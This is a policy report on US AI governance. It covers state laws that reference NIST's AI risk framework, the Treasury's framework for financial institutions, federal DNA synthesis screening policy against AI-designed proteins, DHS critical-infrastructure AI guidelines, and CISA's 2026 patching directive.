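The profile is also an odd choice for an act that covers every kind of AI. A model that predicts loan repayments isn't generative, so most of the profile doesn't apply to it. A lender using one would have to rely on another recognised framework, presumably NIST's main one or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

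The framework may be more useful to a Texas company during an investigation. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose and data, the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations and how the company monitors it after release. A company that has worked through the framework's Map and Measure functions should already have most of these records.

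### Colorado: a duty repealed before it began

Colorado's 2024 act gave NIST's framework a larger role. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions such as those about jobs, housing and credit. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including both deliberate discrimination and unlawful unequal impact. The lender could have faced legal trouble in Colorado over its 60 and 110 refusals.

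Colorado's act required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, whose reasonableness was assessed partly against the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. It also gave a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with such a framework. In Texas, red-teaming alone can be enough for a defence.

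The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked the legislature to revisit it. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025 and only delayed the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from the federal government and the governor.

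The new act drops the duty of care. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that it also drops the compulsory risk management programmes and impact assessments. The repeal removed both references to NIST. The remaining provisions centre on notices to consumers and their rights when automated tools influence important decisions. The attorney general must now write regulations, which was optional under the old act.

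### California: describe your standards, then keep to the description

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. The law names no NIST document, but the framework must cover how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

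A developer could meet this requirement with an answer that gives little detail, because the act makes it describe its approach but not adopt any particular standard. But the developer must also follow whatever framework it publishes, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it writes that it tests its models according to a NIST guideline, it becomes legally bound to do so. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, although customers and the press can compare their promises.

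SB 53 can also give force to federal guidance on reporting serious safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but a developer that makes this choice and doesn't comply with the document violates SB 53.

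### What a court could check

Critics of laws that rely on NIST's framework object that it gives a judge or regulator too little to check. NIST wrote it to suit organisations as different as hospitals, car makers and start-ups, and states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may choose which categories to apply, so it is hard to say when one "substantially complies" with the framework.

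A court could still check, for example, whether the lender kept an inventory, named a responsible executive, tested for bias and recorded the results. It would have more trouble judging whether the lender should have released a model that refuses 110 good borrowers in one group and 60 in the other, which is the decision that affects applicants. A lender with thorough paperwork and a poor decision might look better in court than one with a fairer model and no records. Virginia's 98 percent standard left out a great deal, but anyone could compare a product's score with it.

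Defenders of safe harbours can answer that courts regularly apply loose standards. In negligence cases, judges and juries decide what reasonable care required, often with the help of expert witnesses, and a published framework gives those experts a shared reference. Precise rules would also become outdated quickly because AI products change every few months.

The better argument for the Texas defence is that it rewards companies for testing their own systems for illegal discrimination. Without protection, those tests create evidence that an opponent can use against the company, so its lawyers may prefer that it not run them. The defence is a weaker incentive to adopt NIST's advice, since three of the four ways to qualify don't require the framework.

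Some companies say they follow the framework without any legal reward. Bhavin Shah, founder of the AI company Moveworks, told a House Oversight hearing in June 2025 that NIST's standards were "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of the recommendations, News From The States reported. His testimony suggests that a young company can follow the advice. But such a company would also benefit from a law that rewarded what it already does, and one executive's testimony is weak evidence of how thoroughly companies apply the framework.

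### The Treasury's version for financial institutions

On February 19, 2026, the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a version of NIST's framework that gives outsiders much more to check. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 control objectives, more than three for each of NIST's subcategories. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the Treasury's partnership with the industry, which describes the framework as led by industry, with more than 100 financial institutions taking part and input from agencies including NIST.

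A financial institution starts with a questionnaire that places it at a stage of AI adoption, and the stage determines which controls apply, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A credit union trying out its first chatbot has fewer controls to meet than a bank that uses AI throughout its business. Many controls specify who is responsible and what evidence to keep for auditors and supervisors, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains. These controls go further than NIST's text, which calls for a lender to evaluate fairness and document the results.

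The Treasury's version is also voluntary. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls it "soft law" and predicts that it will become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations even if no regulator formally adopts it. Law firms sell advice on such documents and have some interest in making them sound important, but the prediction is plausible because government examiners already inspect banks regularly. An examiner who wants to know whether a bank controls its AI can now use the Treasury's 230 questions. Most companies outside finance have no examiner, so a detailed list would have less effect on them.

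The industry the controls apply to took the lead in writing them, and such a detailed list can turn risk management into the box-ticking that NIST wanted to avoid. The lender could meet every objective on fairness testing and still not know whether 60 and 110 is good enough.

### Edits on instruction

On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 policy actions. More than 25 of them name NIST. One is for NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (quoted in NIST's 2026 slides for its outside advisory committee). The plan lists this action under protecting free speech and American values. Supporters of the change can fairly argue that advice on the make-up of a company's workforce is a policy preference and doesn't belong in a measurement agency's technical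 guidance.

The main chapters of the 2023 framework contain less of the targeted material than the instruction implies. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in them. Diversity appears in a Govern category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility and in a Map subcategory on the make-up of teams. A Measure subcategory covers the environmental impact of training models. The targeted subjects are more prominent in the generative AI profile, where information integrity and environmental impacts are two of the 12 risks. The instruction names only the framework, so it is unclear whether NIST will also edit the profile. If it does, the changes will affect the document that the Texas defence cites.

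The 2020 act limits what NIST can remove from the framework. It requires the framework to define fairness and bias, and it separately directs NIST to support standards for detecting bias in AI systems and their training data. NIST can drop its advice on diverse teams, but Congress would have to change the law before NIST could drop bias as a subject. The act doesn't mention misinformation or the environment, so NIST could drop those without Congress.

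NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by the end of September 2026, 14 months after the instruction. The online edition, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), now opens with a notice that a revision is in progress, and the March 2026 slides listed the revised framework as future work. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the old version. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new critical infrastructure profile, which will cover sectors such as energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). By then NIST was also updating its communications to call AI "super intelligence", as a new executive order required, and taking comments on a separate framework for evaluating AI systems.

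The revision matters in Texas because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile. If NIST removes information integrity from the list, a company will no longer need to address disinformation to show substantial compliance. The act's prohibitions will stay the same, but the conditions for the defence will change without a vote in the Texas legislature. A later administration could change those conditions again by restoring the deleted passages or adding its own demands. A new title could also cause trouble, since the act cites the profile by its full name.

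Legislators had a practical reason to accept this risk, because a law that cites a single edition can fall behind, as the Pentagon did when it kept testing contractors against an old revision of SP 800-171. Ohio's 2018 data breach law compromises by following new editions of the frameworks it names but giving businesses a year to adapt. The Texas act provides no transition period. Courts in some states have also objected to laws that adopt future federal changes in advance, reasoning that legislators may not hand over their power in this way. A law that offers an optional defence is less exposed to that challenge than one that imposes a duty.

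Political edits could also weaken the framework's standing abroad, because foreign governments have less reason to align their policies with a document that changes with each administration. In its 2025 comments to the White House on the Action Plan, IBM urged the government to keep using the framework to bring allies' AI policies into line with American ones. Schlenoff, a NIST official, quoted that passage in a 2026 presentation.

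The Texas defence also accepts other recognised frameworks, so companies there don't have to rely on NIST's. The White House can't rewrite ISO/IEC 42001, and a company that has built its procedures around that standard need not follow NIST's revisions. But ISO charges for its standards, and an outside audit to certify compliance costs far more, while NIST's documents are free. The companies most likely to depend on NIST's current text are therefore small ones, which can least afford to redo their procedures when it changes.

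## DNA synthesis screening: a safeguard attached to research grants

A lender that follows NIST's framework still decides for itself how much risk to accept. Federal officials wanted a firmer safeguard against the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and attached it to research grants. The safeguard operates outside the AI system, at the companies that make DNA to order.

A researcher who needs a gene sends its sequence of chemical letters, called nucleotides, to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. A careful supplier first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags a match, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use, then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* uses the example of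 a smallpox virus protein. The protein's genetic code is already public, so the supplier's check is one of the few remaining barriers to obtaining the physical material. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA on the spot, and no supplier sees those sequences.

For years screening was voluntary. The government issued guidance in 2010, suppliers turned it into an industry standard, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Gammack points out in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Gammack works for a DNA supplier, which would benefit if its competitors had to bear the same costs. But unequal costs are the main flaw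 in a voluntary system, so that interest doesn't weaken the argument.

### Why AI raised the stakes

AI chatbots may give people with little training some of the knowledge they lack, which makes it more important to control the materials. Specialised AI design tools can also make screening less reliable. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and these tools can design a protein that does the same job as a known one but has a different sequence.

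*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence would do, regardless of how closely it resembles known sequences. The work would start with toxins, the easiest case, and move on to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. Until such software works well, suppliers depend on comparing sequences.

### What the 2023 order asked of each agency

Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 divided the work on DNA synthesis screening among several agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a screening framework, including criteria for deciding which sequences are dangerous. In the same period, NIST had to start working with industry on specifications for effective screening, security for the screening databases, and ways to check suppliers' compliance.

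Once the framework existed, the agencies that fund life-science research had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security had the same time to design stress tests of the screening, and then had to report the results every year. None of this legally required suppliers to screen, but those that didn't would lose customers with federal grants.

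OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, the first working day after its deadline. OSTP presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI and so gain its benefits in synthetic biology. Suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, and could choose their own software. The length would fall to 50 on October 13, 2026, according to Rutgers University's instructions to laboratories. The definition of a sequence of concern would also widen then to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a pathogen on a government control list.

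In practice, the grant condition depended on the supplier's word. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) explains that a grantee could comply by checking the supplier's website for a statement that it followed the framework. In one such statement, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, Eurofins Genomics "self-attests" to complying. Rutgers told its lead researchers that following the framework was their responsibility. The Pentagon had relied on self-assessment in the same way for SP 800-171.

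### Nine days in spring 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this did not cancel the framework or change the funding agencies' start date of April 26. On May 5, he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was due in early August 2025, but OSTP took 15 months longer.

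In the meantime, a university official could reasonably have concluded either that the funding condition still applied or that it didn't. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the new order as countermanding the funding requirements. An HHS page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still described them as a condition of funding, under a notice that a new framework would follow. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the old framework as still in force on October 2, 2026, and warned that suppliers would have to apply the wider definition 11 days later without the guidance the government had promised.

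The administration finished another part of Order 14292 first, ending federal funding in July 2026 for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The policy generally exempts purely computational work, even if it produces designs for new agents, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That exemption makes ordering synthetic DNA the main point at which anyone outside the laboratory would check a dangerous design before it was physically made.

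### How well software catches AI-designed proteins

While the grant condition was in doubt, researchers were learning how much AI had weakened the screening. Two Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, wrote a technical report on the problem. The publication list accompanying Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates it October 27, 2023, three days before Biden signed his order. A larger team, including staff of DNA suppliers and makers of screening software, published the full study in *Science* in October 2025.

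Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, but made none of the proteins. Screening software that DNA suppliers use missed thousands of the variants. With updates the team developed, the software caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work, according to computer predictions.

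The companies made the repair quickly by the standards of federal rulemaking, though no law required it, but nothing obliged suppliers to install the update. Some of the researchers also work for companies that sell the software or the DNA, so an independent test would be useful. The 97 percent figure applies to the design tools in the study, and later tools may produce variants that are harder to catch. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) have since returned to the weaknesses of this kind of screening in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

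Nobody made the proteins in the Science study, so it could not show how many undetected variants would work. NIST studied that question in the laboratory with Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier. The researchers used safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, had AI tools design new versions at three levels of difficulty, and measured how active those versions were. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, versions whose predicted shape resembled the original did not necessarily keep its function.

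A count of sequences that escape the software therefore probably overstates how many could do harm. Tests on harmless stand-ins can't establish by how much, since a design tool that fails on one harmless protein might do better on a particular toxin. NIST has since scaled up the method. With Harvard Medical School and the Align Foundation, it measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models and found that performance varied by model. A later test of about 40,000 variants took just over two months from receiving the designs to finishing the data, fast enough to test new design tools soon after they appear.

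### A pass mark with two conditions

NIST also tests the suppliers' ordinary screening. It first had to find out whether the makers of the screening software agreed on what counts as dangerous. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues describe how NIST sent the makers unlabelled sequences and compared their answers with its own. Every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements came from a single tool. They often arose from a different definition of a sequence of concern, so a clearer definition would remove some of them.

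In August 2025 NIST turned this into a monthly test, which it runs with help from three outside organisations, IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA. A supplier receives 1,000 sequences and marks each one "flag" or "no flag". NIST's partners score only 400 of them, 200 dangerous and 200 harmless. To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and get more than 75 percent of its answers right overall.

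The second condition matters because a supplier could catch all 200 dangerous sequences by flagging everything. It would then be right about only half of the 400 scored sequences and would fail. Virginia's face recognition law had no such condition. NIST's overall threshold still allows many false alarms, which is sensible because a false alarm usually takes some staff time, while a miss could lead a supplier to ship dangerous DNA.

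By July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences, or about 193 of the 200. NIST does not name the suppliers. Those that volunteer for a test are probably more careful than those that don't, and they know they are being tested.

NIST came closer to real conditions in June 2025, when it ordered DNA containing fragments of poxviruses, including the smallpox virus, for its work on diagnostic tests. The first supplier flagged the order and asked for more information about the customer. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers. Of the twelve orders, suppliers processed three without follow-up and asked at least some questions about the other nine. The suppliers that asked nothing might not have screened the order, might have judged the fragments safe, or might have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The exercise shows how much suppliers' procedures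 differ, but because NIST ordered under its own name, it doesn't show how they would treat an impostor.

NIST's other results include a draft standard guide for suppliers, printed as an annex to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report on workshops NIST funded. NIST staff also contributed to international standards for synthetic DNA. NIST credits the screening work to its biology and cybersecurity programmes, and its list of results includes nothing from CAISI, which mainly tests AI models.

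### The policy of November 2026

The replacement finally appeared on November 5, 2026, as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Like the old framework, it is tied to research funding, but a supplier's own assurance is no longer enough. The table compares the two, drawing on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

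| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence of screening | The supplier's own statement | Use of a screener that NIST has verified |
| List of approved suppliers | None; buyers look for the statement | Public list kept by HHS with the Agriculture Department |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
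| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
| Start | April 26, 2025 | In stages, with full effect in October 2027 |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. These penalties give universities a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

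The new arrangement gives NIST more influence than it usually has. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screeners and red-team both screeners and suppliers. The 2023 order had assigned stress-testing to Homeland Security. NIST still can't fine anyone, but a screener that fails its tests can't serve suppliers that sell to federal grantees. In this small market, that lets NIST decide who can sell, even though its mission includes helping the industry grow.

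NIST also has little time. Its benchmark uses 200-nucleotide sequences, and in October 2026 the agency was still working on a 50-nucleotide version. Shorter sequences are harder to judge because harmless organisms are more likely to share them by chance. NIST's duties under the policy also depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubted that the money would come, although he called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story by Science's news staff, reports his comments.

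王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but objected that some important wording remains vague and that someone could spread an order for short pieces across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the benchtop machines already in laboratories, since the policy covers only new ones and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back the old. She also noted that people can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. These objections would apply equally to a statute with the same terms.

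### Buyers without federal grants

Attaching the safeguard to research grants let the government act quickly, without a vote in Congress. OSTP wrote the first framework in six months, and the grant condition was due to reach laboratories a year later. But the next president put the condition in doubt with one executive order, and a later president can revise the 2026 policy just as easily.

A grant condition also cannot bind a privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and would be an obvious choice for a buyer who wanted to avoid questions. To judge the policy, one would mainly need to know how much of the market falls outside it, and neither NTI nor CITI Program gives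 a figure.

A US condition could have some effect on foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that they may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This incentive would not affect firms that don't want those customers, including any among the roughly 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers that ChinaTalk places in China.

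Order 14292 also asked for legislative proposals to cover research without federal funding. The advocacy group ARI urged Congress to clarify the government's powers in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). One option was to use the statutes under which HHS and the Agriculture Department already control dangerous pathogens. On June 3, 2026, researchers, former White House officials and technology executives called for compulsory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, though such a law would place no new duties on their products.

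The leading Senate bill is S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and it would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. Its provisions include audits, random adversarial tests and the possible loss of a supplier's approved status, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. NTI recommends merging S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and covering every supplier that sells to US or foreign customers, whoever pays.

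Another House bill, H.R. 3029, would leave screening voluntary. It would have NIST do measurement research, bring suppliers and customers together in a consortium, and report to Congress within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting. California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought to require screening within the state, but Gammack warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

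A week after the new policy appeared, NTI wrote that it was aiming for a federal law early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these federal bills not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

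## Homeland Security's critical infrastructure guidelines: a planned mandate that was never issued

Grant conditions can do little for power grids, pipelines and water systems, whose owners are mostly companies and local governments with no federal research money to lose. Under Executive Order 14110, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would instead write voluntary AI guidelines for them, and other officials would then work on making the guidelines compulsory. DHS finished the guidelines on time, but no agency made them binding.

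### The calendar in section 4.3

Section 4.3 of the order covered critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would badly damage the country's security, economy or health. Federal policy divides these systems into 16 sectors, such as energy, dams and food, and assigns each at least one lead agency. For example, the Treasury leads on financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency on water.

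President Biden's order gave the lead agencies and the relevant regulators 90 days to assess how AI could expose their sectors to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and required them to repeat the assessment every year. DHS had 180 days from the signing to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. Once the guidelines were complete, the national security adviser and the OMB director had 240 days to coordinate agencies' efforts to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof, through regulatory or other appropriate action", according to the Federal Register.

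| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies assess AI risks in their sectors | January 29, 2024 | Agencies submitted 17 assessments |
| DHS writes guidelines | April 27, 2024 | DHS completed them on April 26 and published them on April 29 |
| Officials coordinate steps towards a mandate | December 22, 2024 | No mandate followed |
| | | President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 |

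The mandate clause required officials to take steps towards a mandate within the 240 days, but not to complete one. It applied only to agencies that already had authority over infrastructure. It merely encouraged independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to consider requirements of their own.

### What the sector agencies found

Nine lead agencies wrote the 17 assessments, one for each sector and a separate one for election systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared them with six basic tasks of risk assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the agencies listed uses of AI well but judged the risks poorly. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 proposed safeguards, such as backup systems or a kill switch for a compromised AI system. But only one considered how likely the harms were, and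 none combined likelihood with severity to determine a level of risk. Ten did not link their safeguards to particular risks at all.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data, but DHS was also at fault because its template did not ask how likely each danger was. Officials at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that these sectors had little history of using AI, so any estimates might have been guesswork. But without estimates, the agencies had no good way to decide which dangers deserved expensive safeguards.

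### The April 2024 guidelines

CISA compared the assessments across sectors, and DHS combined that analysis with existing government policy to write the guidelines. The guidelines were therefore based on agencies' accounts of their own sectors, with input from industry, and not on tests of AI systems. The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS sorted into ten categories, such as forecasting and physical security.

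The guidelines divide the risks into three kinds. A water utility that uses AI to adjust its chemical doses could face all of them:

- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal uses AI to write convincing messages that trick the utility's staff into revealing passwords.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** An intruder tampers with the data that the dosing system relies on, so that it chooses the wrong dose.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** The system copes badly with unusual conditions, such as a flood, and staff trust it too much to notice. No attacker is involved.

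The law firm Hogan Lovells also lists model theft and poor maintenance among the problems covered. DHS organised its advice for all three kinds of risk around the four functions of NIST's framework. In its announcement, DHS (2024) described this advice as a strategy that owners and users "can consider". To mandate it, an agency would first have had to turn broad advice into duties that an inspector could check.

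### The report on weapons

Section 4.4 of Biden's order asked DHS to evaluate whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing the relevant models, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed a 24-page report in late April 2024, and DHS made it public on June 21, according to MeriTalk.

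For the report, the office consulted weapons and AI specialists, the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. The report focused on chemical and biological weapons, partly because the Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, the office found that AI developers already ran their own evaluations and red-teaming, but their methods varied.

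Among other measures, the office recommended a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards. It also called for better protection of model weights against theft and stricter standards for access to specialised tools, such as software for designing biological molecules or working out how to make a given chemical.

The office did not ask for new regulation, although the president had invited it to. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that she thought existing laws, such as those on exports and intellectual property, gave the government a good deal to work with, and that physically making such weapons remained hard. The office might revisit the question if it found gaps. She thought a proposed safe harbour from prosecution for people who report a danger,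 including one they had created by accident, might need a regulation.

### The advisory board's framework

Section 4.3 also required DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The members DHS announced in April 2024 were technology and infrastructure executives (including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic), civil rights leaders, academics and public officials. The board concluded that everyone in the chain from cloud provider to infrastructure operator needed clearer guidance, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*.

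On November 14, 2024, DHS published the resulting Roles and Responsibilities Framework, which proposes voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector (Federal News Network, *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*). This division is useful because a water utility usually cannot inspect a model it has bought and depends on the developer to design and test it properly. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) praised the framework as targeted and practical.

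The framework was based on the judgement of the board and the department. CISA officials told GAO that, like the sector assessments, it dealt with how severe a harm could be but not how likely it was. Some of the companies with responsibilities under the framework had executives on the board. The executives' knowledge made the advice more realistic, but they had little reason to propose duties that would be costly to carry out.

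### Why no mandate followed

The 240 days ended on December 22, 2024, while Biden was still president. Trump revoked the order 29 days later, and no agency appears to have proposed a regulation based on the guidelines.

Even an agency that proposed a mandate on the last day could not have finished it before the change of president, because public comment alone commonly takes 30 to 60 days. Officials had also known since early November that Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, would decide what happened to any unfinished proposal.

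An earlier start would have faced legal challenges in some sectors. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of public water systems, based on a new reading of its existing powers. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement in October 2023, the month Biden signed the AI order. An AI requirement for water systems would have met the same objection.

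The evidence for a mandate was also thin. GAO published its audit on December 18, four days before the deadline, and its findings would have helped anyone who wanted to challenge a mandate. OSHA lost its 1992 case because it had not shown a significant risk for each substance, and a regulator relying on the sector assessments could not have shown how likely most of the harms were. Binding rules were probably not close even before the revocation ended the plan.

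The week of the revocation, acting Homeland Security secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including the AI board. The second round of sector assessments had been due that month, but the order requiring them was no longer in force.

DHS had agreed with GAO's recommendation to improve its instructions for the assessments and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025. That month Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS paused the related work. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS's new target was March 31, 2027, according to GAO.

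### What CISA can order

CISA's strongest power is over the government's computers. Federal information security law lets it issue Binding Operational Directives without public comment. The CIO Council's *DHS Binding Operational Directive (BOD)* defines such a directive as a compulsory direction to executive branch agencies. These directives do not cover national security systems.

CISA has much less power over private companies. It used to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, but Congress let that authority expire in July 2023. Callahan told Nover that it would be great to have the authority back. The incident-reporting regulation that Congress ordered in 2022 is meant to make infrastructure operators report attacks, but not to adopt particular safeguards.

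CISA's main AI publications in 2025 were advisory. In January it issued a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, and in May it joined other US and allied agencies in publishing advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. In December CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency led work on a guide to using AI safely in the control systems of physical plants. Like the 2024 guidelines, the guide was voluntary and was meant for many of the same operators.

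### The directive of June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, gave DHS 30 days to issue directives through CISA on defending civilian federal systems. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on June 10, CISA (2026) said AI might further shorten the time between the release of a software patch and the first attacks on systems that have not installed it.

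The directive tells agencies which flaws to fix first. They must consider four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How much control would a successful attack give?

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. Agencies may leave less dangerous flaws for longer, in some cases until the next system upgrade.

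CISA tested the scheme on the records of one large civilian agency. About 1 percent of the flaws there would have needed a fix within three days, and more than 60 percent could have waited for the next upgrade. This is better evidence than the 2024 guidelines had, because CISA counted real flaws, but other agencies may have a different mix. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. CISA's Chris Butera said the agency chose three days over 24 hours after considering what was achievable.

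In late October 2026, attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 27, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, that CISA had given federal agencies until October 29 to address them.

Directive 26-04 covers only part of what the 2024 guidelines covered. It helps defend against attackers who use AI, but it does not require agencies to check whether their own AI systems are reliable.

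DHS has also used a separate power against one AI developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. On July 24, 2026, Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their networks. The order followed a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews risks in government purchases. DHS cited DeepSeek's storage of data in China and research that had found serious flaws in its iPhone app, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, which CISA decides. Private infrastructure operators can still use DeepSeek's products.

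### How far the directive reaches private companies

Some suppliers must follow similar rules because they sell to the government. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, responded to the directive within a week and made its matching rules on finding and fixing flaws mandatory by December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). The directive does not bind contractors directly, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

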